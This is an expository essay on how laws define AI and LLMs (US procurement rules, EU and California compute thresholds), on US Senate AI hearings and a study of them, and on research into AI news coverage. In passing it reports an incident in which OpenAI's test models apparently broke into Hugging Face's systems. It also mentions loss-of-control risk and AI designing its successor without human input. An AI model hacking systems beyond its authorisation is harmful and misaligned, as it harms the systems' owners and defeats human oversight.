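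A vendor whose product counts as an LLM has to supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or system, help for users and a way to report biased answers. The contract must include the order's two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If the vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

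The Department of Energy then expanded the definition for its own contracts in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to purchasing staff with the same title as Vought's memo. The letter starts with the order's wording and adds that LLMs are "typically transformer-based" models that predict the next token and can produce code as well as prose. The two parts match Jurafsky and Martin's two senses of "language model", the assistant and the word predictor. The letter doesn't explain how to treat a system that fits only one.

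The letter also narrows the rules to purchases where AI or an LLM is a "predominant function", and gives Microsoft Office as an example of a product that may be exempt. Vought's memo still covers an LLM inside a word processor.

The letter wrongly attributes part of its definition of AI to the 2019 defence act. The passage, which describes a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, comes from the OECD and does not appear in the act's definition as Schuett quotes it. The letter also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. Under the act, a rule-based planning program could count as AI because planning is one of the human-like tasks listed in the definition. Officials using the letter could therefore classify the same software differently from officials using the act.

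### Computing thresholds in the EU

European and Californian rules replace "vast" with a number. They count the arithmetic that a computer performs during training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer does about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameters.

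The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with more concrete criteria. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines identify a model as general-purpose if its training exceeded 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

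PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one example from the guidelines, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²², just below the threshold. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025), the Commission's earlier working paper had suggested a threshold of 10²², which would have included this model. Another example in the guidelines has only 1 billion parameters, about a quarter as many, but meets the threshold because a much longer training run took it to 6.5 × 10²³.

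The Commission's computing threshold is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), points out that a model below it may still qualify as general-purpose and one above it may not, depending on whether it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines leave undefined. A weather model would probably not qualify, however much computing it used. A program that only transcribes speech might not qualify either, although it outputs text.

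A higher figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, marks models that may present "systemic risk", according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Their developers must assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control, as well as provide the documentation required for other general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can apply even to models a company never releases.

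### California's frontier threshold

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a foundation model by its broad training data, "generality of output" and adaptability to many tasks, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This is close to what Bommasani and colleagues meant by the term. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. That total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and other later changes, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has additional duties.

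Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the EU's systemic-risk figure but about a third of California's threshold.

California's lawmakers deliberately chose a narrow definition. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to the bill excluded foundation models below the threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers it covered. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. If Congress adopts a federal definition, the department must align its recommendations with that definition as far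 as the purposes of the state law allow.

Computing power suits the first two aims, since a developer can estimate it in advance with one multiplication. Outsiders have found it harder to estimate, because the leading companies usually keep their figures secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms.

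backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes training after the initial run. A commenter there pointed out that "most" still leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold. If one does, Anthropic is a frontier developer in California, but its smaller models would still not be "frontier models", even if they outperformed a rival's larger one.

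This is a serious problem for a definition meant to identify the most capable models. California's law has already failed to cover one incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ since June, and he expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company trains its models more efficiently. That claim flatters Anthropic, but the proposal would still bring more of its models under regulation.

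A lower threshold would help only for a while if efficiency keeps improving. Suppose developers need a third as much computing each year as they did the year before to reach a given level of ability. Then a tenfold reduction in the threshold would make up for about two years of progress.

### Four systems under four definitions

The table shows how the definitions apply to BERT, a chatbot, an image generator and a coding agent. The chatbot and the agent use the same leading model from 2026, and the image generator produces no text. The classifications are interpretations of the legal wording, not official rulings.

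| System | US "AI" (2019 act) | US "LLM" (2025 order) | EU "general-purpose AI model" | California "frontier model" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | Probably not; it fills in missing words but does not answer prompts | Almost certainly not; its training took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | The model inside it is | Only if training the model took over 10²⁶ operations |
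| Image generator | Yes | No, though agencies should use the guidance where practicable | Yes, if training took over 10²³ operations and it can do a wide range of tasks | Only if training took over 10²⁶ operations and its output is general enough |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, if it also replies in ordinary language; the Energy Department's version mentions code | The model inside it is | Same answer as for the chatbot |

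BERT's figure comes from the same formula. Its larger version has 340 million parameters, and Google's researchers trained it on 3.3 billion words of text, going through them about 40 times. Rogers and Luccioni count BERT as an LLM, but it falls outside all three of the newer legal definitions. Their definition excludes the image generator, while the EU's guidelines explicitly include text-to-image models.

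The answers for the coding agent and the chatbot are the same in the EU and California columns because both definitions concern the trained model. Engineers can give that model a web browser, passwords and permission to run programs without changing its computing total, but those additions let an agent damage someone else's systems. Other parts of these laws can deal with how companies use a model, but the threshold is no basis for separating the two products.

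### Should the law have its own definitions?

Legal definitions have good reasons to differ from technical ones. A research paper that counts a table of word frequencies as an LLM at worst confuses some readers, but if the federal purchasing order used the same definition, the seller of an old speech recogniser that relies on such a table might have to document the product's ideological neutrality. A legal definition should also settle borderline cases that researchers can leave open, because companies need to know whether they have to comply.

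Schuett proposes six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover things that need no regulation or miss things that do, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the flexibility requirement. They are too vague and cover harmless game-playing programs, and some miss dangerous systems. For example, an autonomous car that fails to recognise pedestrians might not count as AI under a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals.

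He proposes defining a law's scope by the sources of risk instead of the term "AI". These could be a technique, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error); an application, such as facial recognition; or a capability, such as acting physically on the world. Under this approach, the Seattle employees would only have needed to know whether the rules covered software that reads licence plates, not whether that software was AI. But lawmakers would have to anticipate the risks, which is difficult with a model that people can adapt to thousands of uses.

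Krafft and colleagues were right that a poor definition can misdirect regulation, but the main problem with the later California and federal definitions was that they didn't match the harms lawmakers had described, rather than that they were vague. California's 10²⁶ threshold is about as precise as a legal definition can be, yet it didn't cover an incident of the kind that worries its supporters. The federal order is vague about "vast" datasets, but this does little harm because every major chatbot plainly qualifies. The problem is that its definition covers text, while two of the order's three complaints concern images.

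A narrow threshold can still be the right choice if someone keeps it up to date. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes this case, and adds that the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether California keeps revising what "frontier" means. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, that models behind the frontier might one day need separate legislation. But an annual recommendation to the legislature is a slow way to update a threshold that a single training method can make obsolete. The EU's indicative threshold is easier to adapt, but it leaves developers near the line unsure of their position.

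Other states, including New York and Illinois, have followed California in passing frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US bills often use a high computing threshold. California may now move away from relying on one. The Governor's November 2026 announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, recommends baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, whatever the size of their models. Those duties would depend on how "AI company" is defined, and therefore on the term "AI", which Schuett advises lawmakers to avoid.

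The recommendations would also let the state limit "recursive self-improvement", which the announcement describes as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Companies already use AI for much of their research, but engineers are still involved. Taken literally, the description would not cover a company whose staff approved each new design, even if AI did all the other work.

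## What witnesses and senators said in hearings on AI

Legislators who want to regulate AI often begin by asking its developers to define it. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff told OpenAI's Sam Altman that any law would have to define what it covered, and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman said the easiest test was the computing power used in training, with a threshold that could fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to test capabilities, such as whether a model could manipulate people or help create new biological agents. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). California later chose the computing-power test and ran into the problem Altman had described with more efficient algorithms.

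Altman's advice was good, but it came from the head of a company that the law would regulate. Legislators at hearings often get advice from people with such a stake in the law, so it matters who testifies and how senators interpret the testimony.

### Three shared understandings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines by theme and found three ideas about AI that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up.

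One claim made at the hearings was that AI will bring vast benefits. Altman said OpenAI was working on tools that could one day help with climate change and cancer. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is over 200 times that of the US stock market. Leach argues that promises on this scale make any present harm seem worth accepting, and that hardly anyone asked who would receive the benefits.

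Witnesses and senators also spoke of AI as inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes American values and interests. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

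Leach finds these ideas contradictory, because witnesses said that nobody can stop AI but that strict rules would stall it. The claims can both be true if AI may keep advancing somewhere whatever the US does, while strict rules could make American companies lose their lead. Altman described the danger this way, warning against slowing American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead.

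### What happened to the qualifications

Leach also argues that senators often repeated witnesses' promises without their caveats. At the May hearing, Altman said of curing cancer and tackling climate change, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." In July, Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses" of AI and gave curing cancer as his first example.

The transcripts make this pair less convincing. Blumenthal mentioned "the promises of curing cancer" in his opening statement in May, before Altman testified, though the two had met privately. Leach also cuts the July remark short. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) transcript for 25 July 2023, the same sentence goes on to call these "potentially productive uses", which is a qualification, though a weaker one than Altman's.

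At the July hearing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio testified that human-level AI could arrive "within a few years or decades". Blumenthal later dropped that qualification when he said of superhuman AI, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away", and suggested it was perhaps just a couple of years off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the risks from truly autonomous models were probably more than two or three years away, though perhaps not much more. Bengio then repeated, in the same round of questions, that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research.

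Witnesses could also restate their earlier claims in weaker terms. In May Blumenthal read out an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychology professor who had founded AI companies, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world", which is much vaguer than a threat to human existence.

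Witnesses and reporters also changed the wording. Altman said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", but in July Bengio quoted him as saying "terribly wrong". On the day of the May hearing, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) reported him as saying the technology could solve humanity's biggest problems. He had said that OpenAI's future tools might help address some of them.

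### How far the study can be trusted

Leach appears to have coded the hearings alone, and quotes selected passages without reporting how often each idea came up. Readers therefore cannot tell whether qualifications were lost more often than corrections like Bengio's were made, or whether a second coder would have found the same themes.

Leach was looking for familiar visions of technological progress and for ideas of the public interest that suit industry, which also affected the results. Someone looking for fears would have found many. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, listed lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. In July he described Kenyan workers who screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT and, according to the Wall Street Journal, earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average. Leach is right that the hearings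 contained many large promises, but the May and July transcripts do not support the view that present harms went largely unconsidered.

Leach describes ideas passing from industry to senators, but the dates don't always fit. In May 2023, Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Dally used the same image four months later, at the third hearing, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* record dates to 12 September. Coons also spoke in May, long before Gupta testified at the fifth hearing. He could have taken the idea from Altman, who had called for American leadership and democratic values earlier in the same session, but both themes are so common in US politics that he hardly needed to.

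Appeals to the nation could also support regulation. Leach quotes Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an American way of "putting things in place", then turns to Gupta, who wanted a hands-off approach. In the July transcript, Klobuchar is calling for "guardrails" and complaining that the US defers to other countries on technology rules.

Industry witnesses also disagreed about whether AI's development was inevitable. According to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*, Dally said no nation or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. But Amodei had told the subcommittee in July that the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment had bottlenecks, and Altman had said in May that the US could use its position in that supply chain to set international standards. Dally's employer sold the chips, so he had a commercial reason to deny that controlling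 them would work.

Blumenthal predicted that a pause would not happen, which is different from saying that it could not, and as a senator he had some influence over the outcome. Leach has good grounds for criticising him on this point, but goes too far in writing that neither he nor Altman would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Altman rejected a six-month pause, but he proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems, and agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that it should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Blumenthal supported licensing and said Congress should ban some uses of AI altogether.

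Leach applies a stricter standard of evidence to the witnesses than to some of the study's own claims. In one footnote, Leach cites 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4, a figure OpenAI never published, to indicate how much data these systems consume, but a parameter count doesn't measure training data. Leach also writes that AI models copy and do not learn, and that they will never live up to the industry's promises. The first claim was already contested when the study appeared, and later work by OpenAI's Astra model on gaps between prime numbers counts against it, because a model can't copy a result that doesn't exist yet. The second claim is more certain than the evidence allows.

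### Who testified

Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and puts industry representatives at "ten of sixteen". But the study's own appendix lists 21 witnesses:

| Leach's label | Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | Altman, Amodei, Dally, Gupta, Christina Montgomery (IBM), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender) | 8 |
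| Technology industry and another field | Marcus, Bengio, Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google) | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), William Saunders (formerly of OpenAI) | 2 |
| No technology label | Russell and three other academics, three media representatives, one state official | 8 |

Industry's share is therefore 38%, 52% or 62%, depending on whether it includes people with mixed and former ties. The highest figure roughly matches ten out of sixteen, but it counts Saunders, who had left OpenAI, as industry. Even a 62% majority is too small to justify "overwhelmingly".

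The labels also group together witnesses with different interests. Ahmed, Colman and Gupta ran much smaller companies than Microsoft or NVIDIA, and testified at a hearing on election deepfakes. The media witnesses also represented an industry, whose interests can conflict with those of AI companies. Klobuchar had argued in May that AI developers should pay local news organisations for their content.

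One subcommittee held all six hearings during a single Congress, so the mix of witnesses may not be typical. On the same day as Dally's testimony, a Senate Commerce subcommittee also held a hearing on AI. Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, lists four witnesses. None was an AI developer, but two led or represented trade associations for software and technology companies. The others were a university dean and the director of a human-rights group.

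Industry testimony can also be more uniform than it was in these hearings. Leach cites research by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who studied more than fifteen Senate Commerce hearings between 2015 and 2020. Waldman found that technology executives in every one presented privacy as a matter of users controlling their own data, an approach that places few obligations on the companies collecting it.

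An academic title doesn't guarantee independence either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article that called for more evidence before governments passed strict AI rules. Five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had business ties that the article did not disclose. Such calls can benefit companies facing regulation because gathering evidence takes time. Altman and Amodei, by contrast, both asked Congress to act in 2023.

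### Hawley's question about public opinion

At the May hearing, Hawley asked Altman about a paper he called "Large Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion". He said it showed that a model given a particular set of news sources could predict people's opinions "with remarkable accuracy". He then asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to work out how to influence voters.

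Hawley added the word "large" to the title of *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023). The paper's main model was BERT, which fills in missing words. The researchers chose it partly because its original training text was limited to Wikipedia and a collection of books, so they could be more confident that any change came from the news they added.

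In the first of their two studies, they trained a separate copy of BERT on a week of coronavirus coverage from each of four outlets: CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and National Public Radio. They then turned survey questions into sentences with a gap, such as one saying that closing most businesses was "[BLANK]" to address the outbreak. The original BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188. If the Fox copy had given it 0.282, the score would have been 0.282 ÷ 0.188, or 1.5, meaning that the coverage had made the word 50% more likely. Their final method also added up the probabilities of synonyms such as "required". They compared the scores with the share of each outlet's audience who gave that answer in Pew Research Center surveys.

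The correlation was 0.458, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. BERT without the extra news scored 0.274, and a simple model that counted three-word strings scored 0.237. When Chu and colleagues used the scores to estimate what share of people would choose each answer, their error measure was 23.5 percentage points. In the second study, which covered 22 questions about the economy over two years, the correlation was only 0.104.

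These results show a real relationship, which is useful to researchers studying how news affects opinion. They do not show "remarkable accuracy", although the phrase "surprising fidelity", used of such predictions in the paper's abstract, encourages that reading. Hawley was right that the news predated the COVID-19 surveys. But converting scores into percentages required a statistical model fitted to survey answers, so the method still depended on asking the public. The researchers did not try to predict votes or influence anyone in either study. Chu and colleagues wrote that their results did not establish cause and effect, and that AI models could not replace surveys.

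BERT is a large language model by Shanahan's definition and by Rogers and Luccioni's. Chu and colleagues, however, used the phrase for newer systems such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and only suggested that these might predict opinion better. Hawley used it for ChatGPT and "generative AI", so he attributed a result about BERT to those newer systems. A passage of Altman's written testimony, reproduced in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*, describes current AI models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" that take a person's request and predict a likely response, which fits ChatGPT but not BERT.

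The subject changed again in the answers, and no one at the hearing mentioned which model the study had used.

| Source | System | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | BERT with extra training on news | Producing scores that correlate moderately with survey answers about COVID-19 |
| Hawley's question | "Generative AI", especially large language models | Predicting opinion accurately and helping organisations influence voters |
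| Altman's answer | Current chatbots and their successors | Persuading and misleading people in one-to-one conversations |
| Marcus's answer | Chatbots | Changing users' views, perhaps without anyone intending it |

Altman presented persuasion as a "broader version" of the prediction Hawley had described, but they are different abilities. A polling company can predict an election without changing any votes. As evidence about persuasion, Marcus offered an unpublished study of whether biased language models change their users' views, which was more relevant to Hawley's worry than the paper Hawley had cited. When Ossoff later suggested that AI could predict individuals' behaviour with significant accuracy, Altman gave an answer that would have suited Hawley's question too: "I think we don't know the answer to that for sure".

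CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* then said Hawley had asked about large language models "like ChatGPT, which can already predict public opinion". Hawley's worry about elections may still have been reasonable. Chu and colleagues suggested using their method to compare the effects of different phrasings, which would interest any campaign. But their study was not evidence that ChatGPT could do this in 2023.

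Senators used "AI" to cover more than large language models. Alex Padilla pointed out in May that phones already used AI to correct spelling and suggest replies. In July Marsha Blackburn applied the term to car manufacturing, medical diagnosis and Spotify playlists, complaining that the singer Martina McBride had to refresh her country-music suggestions 13 times before a woman appeared. John Hickenlooper, who chaired the Commerce hearing, did separate kinds of AI in his *Opening Statement* (2023), calling Siri and Alexa "Narrow-AI" and contrasting them with ChatGPT. Without such a distinction, listeners could easily apply a warning about one kind of software to all the others.

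### Expertise and self-interest

The best reply to Leach's criticism of industry influence is that developers had information the senators needed. Amodei testified that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to test whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Its tools could supply some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and he expected that within two or three years AI systems would pose a substantial risk of supplying all of them. He said this was an extrapolation. Few people outside the leading companies could have run such tests on their models, so the senators would probably not have heard this evidence if the companies had been excluded.

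Senators admitted that they needed help. John Kennedy asked the May witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it anyway. Blumenthal said that if a new agency lacked scientific expertise, the companies' scientists would "run circles around" it. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run such an agency, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend people. Accepting his help would have let a company suggest who should regulate it.

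Some witnesses argued against their industry's apparent interests. Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts. Altman asked for licensing and independent audits. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

But regulation can also protect established companies. Marcus warned that heavy requirements might keep small competitors out while achieving little, and Altman agreed that rules should not weigh on start-ups. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for more powerful systems on the way to AGI, not for what models could do at the time, so his proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023. The industry was divided on the proposal. IBM's Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of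 AI instead of the technology itself.

Amodei warned that releasing increasingly powerful models for anyone to download was "a very dangerous path". Limiting such releases would also have helped Anthropic, which sold access to its own models and competed with companies that gave theirs away. But Bengio, an academic without the same commercial interest, shared the concern, even though he said he had supported open-source software throughout his career. His agreement makes commercial advantage a poor explanation for the warning, though it doesn't prove that Amodei was right.

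Russell doubted that any government agency could match the companies' resources. He had seen estimates that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US basic research. He therefore wanted regulators to remove any system that broke certain rules, such as one that helped terrorists build biological weapons, until its developer could show that it would never do so again. The developer would then have to produce the evidence of safety and pay for the research behind it.

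## What studies of news coverage find

Studies of AI news disagree partly because they count different things. In May 2023, Sam Altman, who heads a company that sells AI, told senators that the technology could "go quite wrong". A researcher who counts mentions of danger would class a news story quoting him as alarmed, while one who counts sources would class it as led by industry.

### How a content analysis works

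In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets, dates and search terms, then sort the texts they find into categories by stated rules and count them. The search terms can change what the study is about. A search for "AI", for example, also finds articles about Air India. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, retrieved 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but kept only 8,924 as articles about AI. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, left "AI" out of their search because it matched too many authors' initials. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, also searched for "big data", "bot" and "autonomous vehicle". The three studies therefore cover different sets of articles as "AI coverage", and none is limited to language models.

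Coders then read the articles. Suppose a story reports that a company's software finds tumours earlier, and quotes a radiologist who says it misses some. A coder has to decide whether benefits dominate, costs dominate or neither does. Because people disagree about such cases, researchers have several coders classify the same articles and measure how often they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for lucky agreement:

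alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. If two coders disagree on 25% of sentences, and the three categories are equally common, chance alone would produce about 67% disagreement. Alpha is then 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.63.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles for 40 variables. They report alphas generally above 0.80. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) report simple agreement of more than 75% between two coders using three categories. That could mean an alpha not far above 0.6, or lower if most sentences fell into one category.

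Software can process many more articles than human readers can, but it misses things a reader would notice. When Zai and colleagues compared the two approaches, the software identified topics fairly reliably but was worse at identifying speakers' positions. It also exaggerated the role of politicians because it counted everyone an article named, including people who never spoke in it.

Researchers have begun to use language models to code the content of news articles. Piper and Pearman gave each article to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked for the moral of the story in one sentence, then for a few keywords summarizing that moral. They wrote eight versions of the instructions and assigned them at random so that no single wording could determine the results. People who checked the keywords for 100 articles rated 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant.

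Relevance is a weak test, since both "risk" and "progress" would be relevant to the tumour story. On the same articles, the odds that GPT-4o returned a cautionary keyword were about half of Gemini's, a gap nearly as large as the one the study found between Chinese and North American newspapers. Both models processed every article, so this didn't favour any region, but the overall share of AI stories classed as cautionary depends heavily on the model used.

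### Coverage before ChatGPT

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Elon Musk came up in 12% of all the articles. Journalists rarely asked whether a product containing AI was the best solution to the problem it was meant to solve.

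A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. The institute's summary describes this third as a share of articles, but Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as a share of the individual sources in the coverage. The two shares can differ because a single article can quote an executive, a professor and a minister.

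The study is still widely cited, but most of the products it lists have little to do with language models. Zai and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a quality newspaper and a tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US. Their sample ran from November 2020 to 17 November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Companies and scientists featured prominently. Most arguments concerned progress or the economy and favoured AI, and few concerned ethics.

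Coverage in the three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, from July 2021 to June 2022, looks less promotional. Benefits dominated in 46% of the 208 articles and costs in 37%. But 100 of those articles came from the Wall Street Journal, which was by far the most favourable to AI. In the New York Times and the Washington Post combined, the balance reversed, with costs dominating in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%.

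Few of the 208 articles contained grand promises, and these usually took up only a sentence or two linked to someone from industry. More articles described AI as falling short of earlier expectations. Only five mentioned massive job losses. The term "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and the articles that used it tended to criticise it.

The sharpest differences concerned who got to speak:

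| People quoted in the article | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People with a stake included university researchers describing tools they were building, so quoting a professor instead of a chief executive did not guarantee an independent view of the product. The figures do not prove that quotations determine an article's tone, because a reporter who already plans a critical article will look for critics, and one writing about a new product will call its maker.

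### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular free news sites in the US, the UK and India. The articles were published in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose slightly more than sixfold, from 132 articles to 842, although the researchers call the increase tenfold in their abstract.

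The "frames" in this study are much smaller than the usual kind. Each is a situation that a word brings to mind. "Warn", for example, implies a person who warns and something to be warned about. A program labelled these situations in 49,120 sentences about AI. After the launch, the share of labels involving danger rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, and the share for warnings tripled. The proportion of articles with at least one danger label rose from 38% to 45%, but articles also mentioned AI a third more often, so each had more chances to include one.

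Two coders then read 400 sentences that contained danger labels, half from before the launch and half from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Some of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences.

Ryazanov and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that the overall narrative shifted from "seemingly balanced to much more alarmist". The coders read only sentences that already mentioned danger, and more than half of the articles after the launch had no danger label. The study period also ended on 31 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's Senate testimony. Accurate reports of that testimony would have raised the count of warnings, so some of the increase may reflect what prominent people were saying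 rather than how reporters chose to write.

Contrary to a common complaint, the share of sentences that presented "AI" as thinking or speaking fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. But the count covered only the word "AI", so it would have missed a sentence in which ChatGPT "said" something. The researchers looked at "ChatGPT" separately and found that it mostly appeared as a party to a conversation, answering questions and receiving requests, while "AI" appeared more often as a tool or a subject of research. Only three of the ten most common roles were the same for both words, so these news sites did not treat ChatGPT and AI as synonyms.

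Newspapers also cover AI differently from social media. Anthis and colleagues compared 371,312 English-language newspaper articles, from 2018 to mid-2024, with 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, which aren't typical of Twitter users. Software grouped words that occur in similar contexts, and the researchers named the groups. They chose "Existential Risk" for a Twitter group that included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". Newspapers gave relatively more space to the components of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, while Twitter posts gave more to social issues, such as European law. The researchers call all these groups frames, but many are topics, including one about robot vacuum cleaners.

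They also interviewed AI professionals, some of whom used different words for different listeners. One data scientist let his family think of his job as something like software engineering, because several of his uncles worked in software. Another told her family, "I just sell data."

More recent counts suggest that news coverage worldwide did not turn against AI after the warnings of early 2023. The GDELT Project's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* describes 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages, published in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Their main themes include education, professional work and governance. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that the media-monitoring firm Carma classed 57% of 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 2025 as positive. Chief executives were the most visible commentators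 and the most consistently positive.

### Is North American news more cautious?

*The Many Morals of AI* covers 12 English-language newspapers and news sites in North America, China, India and the Middle East, from January 2022 to September 2024. Its abstract refers to 12,924 articles about AI, but 4,000 of those are comparison articles that the researchers judged not to be about AI.

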